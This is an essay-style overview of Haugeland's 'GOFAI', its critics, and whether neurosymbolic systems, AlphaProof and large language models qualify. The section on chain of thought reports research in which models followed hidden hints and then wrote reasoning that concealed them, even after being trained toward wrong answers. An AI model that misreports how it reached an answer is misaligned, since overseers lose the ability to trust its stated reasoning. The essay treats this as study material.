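The phrase "for a single task" nearly reverses what Haugeland meant. He told Pagondiotis that GOFAI was the first serious attempt to build machines with the "general, flexible kind of intelligence" that ordinary people have. His 1996 essay did count early problem solvers for specific classes of problems as GOFAI, although some readers have concluded that he excluded narrow symbolic programs altogether. Presumably he saw these problem solvers as steps towards general intelligence. The narrow programs he set aside in 1985 were commercial ones,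 which differ from programs built to test a theory of thinking.

### Was there ever such a programme?

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, objected to the name in "GOFAI Considered Harmful (and Mythical)" (2015). He found Haugeland's description "incoherent" and argued that GOFAI was a "myth" because no such research programme had existed.

The charge of incoherence is hard to sustain against the 1985 book, because Haugeland's two claims are consistent and it is fairly clear what would make either of them false. He was looser about what the name applied to. In 1985 he defined GOFAI as a kind of theory, but by 2006 he was describing it as an attempt to build machines. In 1996 he included narrow problem solvers, although in the same essay he would call a machine's steps reasoning only if the machine could handle an open-ended range of problems. These statements are compatible if GOFAI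 is a project guided by a theory and the narrow programs are early work on that project.

Whether the project existed is a historical question. Haugeland thought it could count as a "paradigm" in Thomas Kuhn's sense, roughly a framework that researchers in a science share for a time. The founders of AI were less united than this suggests. McCarthy recalled that everyone at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, the field's founding meeting, was "pretty stubborn about pursuing the ideas that he had before he came". McCarthy also never made AI's success depend on the claim about people.

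Newell and Simon, however, did make the claim about people. Their 1963 paper "GPS, a Program that Simulates Human Thought" compared the General Problem Solver's steps with what a student said aloud while working on the same kind of logic problem. McDermott had good reason to deny that all symbolic AI researchers shared one theory of mind, and the wider uses of "GOFAI" encourage the mistaken belief that they did. Haugeland exaggerated how widely the programme he described was shared, but at least one leading group was pursuing it.

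### Objections that also apply to deep learning

Deep learning's success has answered some of GOFAI's critics, such as those who doubted that any computer could handle tasks nobody can reduce to rules. Other criticisms concern features that the two approaches share, but treating GOFAI as simply the opposite of deep learning can make it seem that these have been answered too.

Hoffmann and Patni (2025), in *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, compared GOFAI and deep learning with Brooks's kind of robotics. They credited GOFAI with great success at chess and other formal tasks, where every situation is clearly defined and directly available to the program. Early researchers also hoped to control real robots with methods like theorem proving, but had little success. Many newer robots run on deep learning and language models, but Hoffmann and Patni argued that these are "only weakly embodied" and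 inherit some of GOFAI's problems.

Haugeland's objection about understanding is broader still. In 1979, before he coined "GOFAI", he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". In the 1996 essay he criticized every approach then current, including the networks and robots he called new-fangled AI, for producing machines that neither understand nor care. The objection doesn't depend on symbols, so the decline of symbolic AI does not by itself answer it.

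In his 2006 interview, Haugeland argued that people can choose whether to follow a rule they are given, whereas a computer can let one program override another but can't refuse to run the program with the highest priority. He called it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that a person who refuses on grounds of conscience is also just following a higher-priority rule. He also thought that meaning requires responsibility. A theory can be about the world only if the world can show it to be wrong, and this requires scientists who care when theory and observation conflict and will give up the theory if they have to. He was "quite confident" that computational machines were incapable of such responsibility, a stronger position than he had taken ten years earlier.

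The point about refusing programs doesn't support that much confidence. Haugeland had answered Searle's Chinese room argument by pointing to the whole system instead of the processor. By the same reasoning, a processor that can't refuse its program might still be part of a system that can take responsibility, just as a person can take responsibility even though their neurons don't choose whether to fire.

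Smith made a related argument about deep learning without relying on the processor. He called what computers do "reckoning", the word Hobbes had used for all reasoning, and reserved "judgment" for thinking in which the thinker is committed to being right about the world and takes responsibility for the result. A network may label photographs of dogs more accurately than most people, but its training only adjusts the weights until its outputs match the labels people supplied, and only those people care whether there was really a dog. Smith concluded that neither deep learning nor any successor yet proposed would produce judgment.

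## Do neurosymbolic systems and large language models count as GOFAI?

In "What Is Mind Design?" (1996), Haugeland wrote that GOFAI and its newer rivals might be combined, but that it was too soon to tell. Engineers have since combined them in many ways. Large language models blur the line further because they are neural networks that read and write symbols. By the 1985 definition, these systems are not GOFAI, since their developers don't offer them as theories of how people think. It is harder to say whether they have the other three features. For language models, the answer depends largely on whether the reasoning they write out actually produces their answers.

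Haugeland died in 2010 and never saw any of these systems. Applying his definition to them extends his work, and he might have classified them differently.

### Ways to combine networks and symbols

Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or search. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) predicts that they will be AI's third wave, after the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s and the data-driven ones of the 2010s. Unlike Smith's first wave, this third wave is defined only by its methods, not by beliefs about thought.

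The computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted neurosymbolic designs into types in a 2020 lecture, later published as "The Third AI Summer" (2022). *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) used his scheme to classify recent conference papers. The types differ mainly in where the symbols are. In one, the main program is symbolic and calls a neural network as a subroutine, as AlphaGo's search does.

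In another kind of neurosymbolic system, a network turns raw input into symbols and passes them to a symbolic program. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes a system like this that Jiayuan Mao built to answer questions about pictures. A network recognises the objects, such as a red rubber ball and a green glass cube, and a symbolic algorithm works out whether the rubber one is behind the green one. According to Mao, a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth.

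Symbolic programs can also help train a network. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned from geometry problems that a symbolic program had generated. In another design, the network controls the process and calls a symbolic program when necessary. Kautz has since moved towards this design. The University of Virginia's *Neurosymbolic Reasoning* page, which lists his 2025 article "Tools Are All You Need", describes the aim as letting language models use formal reasoning tools.

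Kautz's loosest type of neurosymbolic system takes symbols as input and produces symbols as output, with only a neural network in between. An ordinary language model fits that description even without tools, so it counts as neurosymbolic under this scheme. The label is therefore weak evidence that a system reasons with symbols internally.

### Marcus and the code interpreter

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for hybrids since the 1990s. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), he claimed that the leading companies had adopted the idea without admitting it. In 2023 OpenAI gave its models a code interpreter. The model writes a Python program, an ordinary interpreter runs it, and the model reads the result. The interpreter is symbolic, so Marcus counts the combination as neurosymbolic by definition.

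He then pointed to tasks where the tool makes a large difference. One is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of rings from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger ring on a smaller one. To move *n* rings, the player moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight rings. Apple researchers found that models without access to code broke down at about that size. A model that can run code only has to write a few lines that carry out the method. Song, Yue and Zhang later gave models a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for Apple's puzzles, and found that reasoning models with these tools beat ordinary models at every level of difficulty.

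Marcus also cited Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many subjects, on which xAI's Grok 4 did much better with tools than without. He thought the model's results without tools showed that scaling alone was reaching diminishing returns.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, disagrees with Marcus. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he argued that general methods that exploit more computing power keep outperforming attempts to build in human knowledge. In 2025 he said that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But a Python interpreter contains no human knowledge about the Tower of Hanoi. The engineer Marc Brooker (2025) reads Sutton as warning against building in how we think we think, and sees no conflict with a model that writes and runs code.

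Brooker's reading defends the tools, but it also suggests the best reply to Marcus. The model learned from data when to write a program and what to put in it, and the interpreter would also have run a bad program. Marcus himself notes that all the world's software relies on symbol manipulation. If running software is enough to vindicate symbolic AI, the vindication means little. It shows that computers are useful to neural networks, just as a calculator is useful to people whether or not they have symbols in their heads.

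Marcus has a better example in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he reported that its leaked source code included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, largely one set of if-then rules. These rules are part of the system, unlike the Python programs that the model writes anew for each problem. But the rules still control a piece of software, and nobody has proposed them as a theory of thought.

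Marcus used "GOFAI" in a 2018 paper simply as another name for symbolic AI, but his theory of thought is closer to Haugeland's subject. Much of his experimental work tried to show that people, even infants, can handle abstract variables like the *x* and *y* in *y* = 3*x* + 2. He also suggested that the brain combines perception that resembles deep learning with regions that work more abstractly. On this view, people are partly symbol manipulators, which could be true even if code interpreters had turned out to be useless.

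### A proof checked by Lean

In mathematics, a neural network and a symbolic program can work together more closely. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, combines a language model with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. To see how the work is divided, suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even.

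1. Someone states the theorem in Lean's language: if *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*, then there is a whole number *c* such that *m* + *n* = *c* + *c*.
2. The network suggests *c* = *a* × *b*.
3. Lean works out what is left to prove, which is that (*a* + *a*) + (*b* + *b*) = (*a* × *b*) + (*a* × *b*). This is false for most numbers, so every attempt to finish the proof fails.
4. The network goes back and suggests *c* = *a* + *b*. The remaining equation now follows from the rules of arithmetic, and Lean accepts the proof.

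AlphaProof's network can suggest bad steps, but Lean keeps them out of finished proofs. Fortune (2025) reported that AlphaProof doesn't generate false arguments because it uses Lean, which is true only of the finished proofs. Lean also can't check whether the statement in step 1 captures what the person wanted to prove.

AlphaProof clearly has meaningful symbols. Lean is an interpreted formal system in Haugeland's sense, because it checks formulas by their form alone and the formulas are about numbers. The steps also help to produce the answer. Each time Lean accepts one, it returns what remains to be proved, and the network uses that to choose the next step. If a model instead wrote the whole proof and Lean only checked it, the symbolic part would only filter the model's output. Even in AlphaProof, though, the good ideas come from the network, and Lean has no rule for coming up with *a*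 + *b*.

AlphaProof works only on mathematics. A general-purpose language model with access to Lean could prove theorems and handle unrelated tasks such as planning a holiday, but its range would come from the neural network. AlphaProof's success also doesn't show that mathematicians think by the same process. The system is impressive and partly symbolic, but it isn't GOFAI because it doesn't come with a claim about how people think.

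### Are there symbols inside a language model?

A language model without tools has no separate symbolic program, so any symbols must be in its text or its activations. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain how these are connected in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Layer by layer, it adjusts each list using information from the others. For example, in "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" can come to reflect "class". The model then gives every possible next token a probability, and the system picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

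The text that a large language model processes is digital in Haugeland's sense, since a token is either there or not. It can also be consistently interpreted as English. But the model computes each new token using activations that vary continuously, and Haugeland held that networks like this contain no formal tokens.

Researchers have nevertheless found something like symbol processing in the activations. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, researchers trained a network on short programs in which variables refer to other variables. If *x* is 7, *y* is *x* and *z* is *y*, the network has to work out that *z* is 7. Early in training, it relied on shortcuts tied to particular content. Later it developed a general method, using its activations rather like numbered storage locations and passing information along the chain whatever the variables were called. The researchers showed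 that the network used this method by altering the activations and observing the effect.

That network was trained specially for the task, and the mechanisms in models trained on ordinary text are less reliable. Some of these models appear to have a general mechanism for syllogisms, such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C". But information about the world learned in training can override it, especially when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, mention another mechanism that helps a model complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". It fails when the sentence structure changes slightly.

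The mechanisms found so far in ordinary language models follow rules only approximately, which looks more like Smolensky's account of networks than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. If the symbolic description were exact, the network would be implementing a symbol system, and it could have the first of Haugeland's features in its activations as well as its text. Millière and Buckner leave open whether any of these mechanisms amounts to a classical symbol system.

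The range of these models is much easier to judge. The same model can translate a letter, debug a program and discuss a legal case, which is far more than any symbolic program of the 1980s could do. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics problems may still fail on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Such failures make a model less reliable, but Haugeland asked for an open-ended range of problems, not perfect results on all of them.

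### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Developers now train many models to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like the reasoning Haugeland described, since each step is a string of meaningful symbols and the model reads the earlier steps when it writes the next one. But a chain of thought could also be like the derivation that Haugeland's table program prints after it has already looked up the answer.

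There is a good theoretical reason to think that a language model's chain of thought often contributes to its answer. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in sequence before producing a token. Writing down intermediate results lets it use them in later steps. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie 2026) cites a mathematical result that networks of this type can solve a strictly larger class of problems with a chain of thought than without one. When a network solves a problem that needs the extra steps, its answer must depend partly on the text it wrote.

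Experiments show that a model's chain of thought can also leave out what decided its answer. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested one, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions of the test, its chain of thought mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

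When a model follows a hint and then writes an argument that doesn't mention it, it behaves much like Haugeland's table program. But the experiment focuses on questions where the model can take a shortcut to its answer without writing anything, so it doesn't measure how often this happens on long calculations. An earlier Anthropic study, "Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (2023), tested more directly how much answers depend on the written steps by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes. The answers depended heavily on the steps in some tasks and hardly ever changed in others.

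Work by Kaya Stechly and colleagues (2025), which Millière and Buckner cite, raises a harder problem. They trained small networks to find routes through mazes, pairing each maze with a record of the steps a search algorithm took to solve it. When they swapped in records from other mazes, the trained networks did about as well, and sometimes better. The text a network writes may therefore help it without describing a valid way to reach the answer.

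This matters because Haugeland required the steps to have the right meaning as well as the right effect. As in the letter game, the interpretation has to make the strings true. If a network writes steps that belong to the wrong maze, reading them as steps through the right maze makes many of them false. They might still be useful, but they wouldn't be reasoning about that maze. The experiment used small networks and an artificial task, so it shows that useful text can be meaningless, but not how often this happens in the steps a large model writes.

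Whether a large language model counts as GOFAI probably depends on the problem. When a model writes out the multiplication of two long numbers, its steps may well meet Haugeland's condition, but they don't when it justifies an answer it got from a hint. Even in the multiplication, manipulating symbols is only part of the process, because the network chooses each new token by a calculation on activations.

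Kempt and Lavie conclude that such models do reason, and that "symbolic reasoning", by which they mean reasoning that rests on a grasp of concepts, is unnecessary for many tasks. Their argument doesn't show that symbols in Haugeland's sense are unnecessary, since the models they discuss reason by writing long strings of them. Millière and Buckner are more cautious. They think the case that language models reason is weak if reasoning requires a person who takes the premises to justify the conclusion, but they see growing evidence that these networks can reason "in principle, if not in practice" if it requires only the right kind of processing.

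### What language models suggest about people

Language models can weaken an argument that people think in symbols, though how they work doesn't settle how people think. Fodor and Pylyshyn's evidence for symbols was the systematicity of thought, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Griffiths and colleagues argue that modern neural networks show this ability to recombine ideas, along with other abilities once taken as signs of symbols. In one study, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, an early language model, produced had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. If a network can do these things, people's ability to do them is no longer good evidence that they think in symbols.

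Griffiths and colleagues would still use symbols in psychology to describe the problem a mind solves, but not the process it uses to solve it. Logic might describe what someone is doing when they draw a correct conclusion, while the process in their head is closer to a neural network that approximates logic. Haugeland's theory was about the process, so GOFAI didn't need symbols in the description of the problem, which is the only place this proposal keeps them.

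A defender of GOFAI still has a good reply, because the networks had advantages that children don't. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person experiences roughly 10 to 100 million words of language, while a large model is trained on trillions, and they say that models trained on the human amount are much less impressive. The large models were also trained on sentences, computer code and mathematics, which people had already put into symbols. Perhaps people can learn from so little because, unlike the networks, they start with symbols. Griffiths and colleagues accept that there is a gap, but report that some networks learn rules from only a few examples after training on many similar tasks.

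Both people and language models are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. Someone who manipulated symbols purely by their form wouldn't be swayed by whether the conclusion was believable. But Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the mind's symbol system is sound and something else interferes with it, as when people can't follow a sentence that is grammatical but tangled. People and models may also make this mistake for different reasons.
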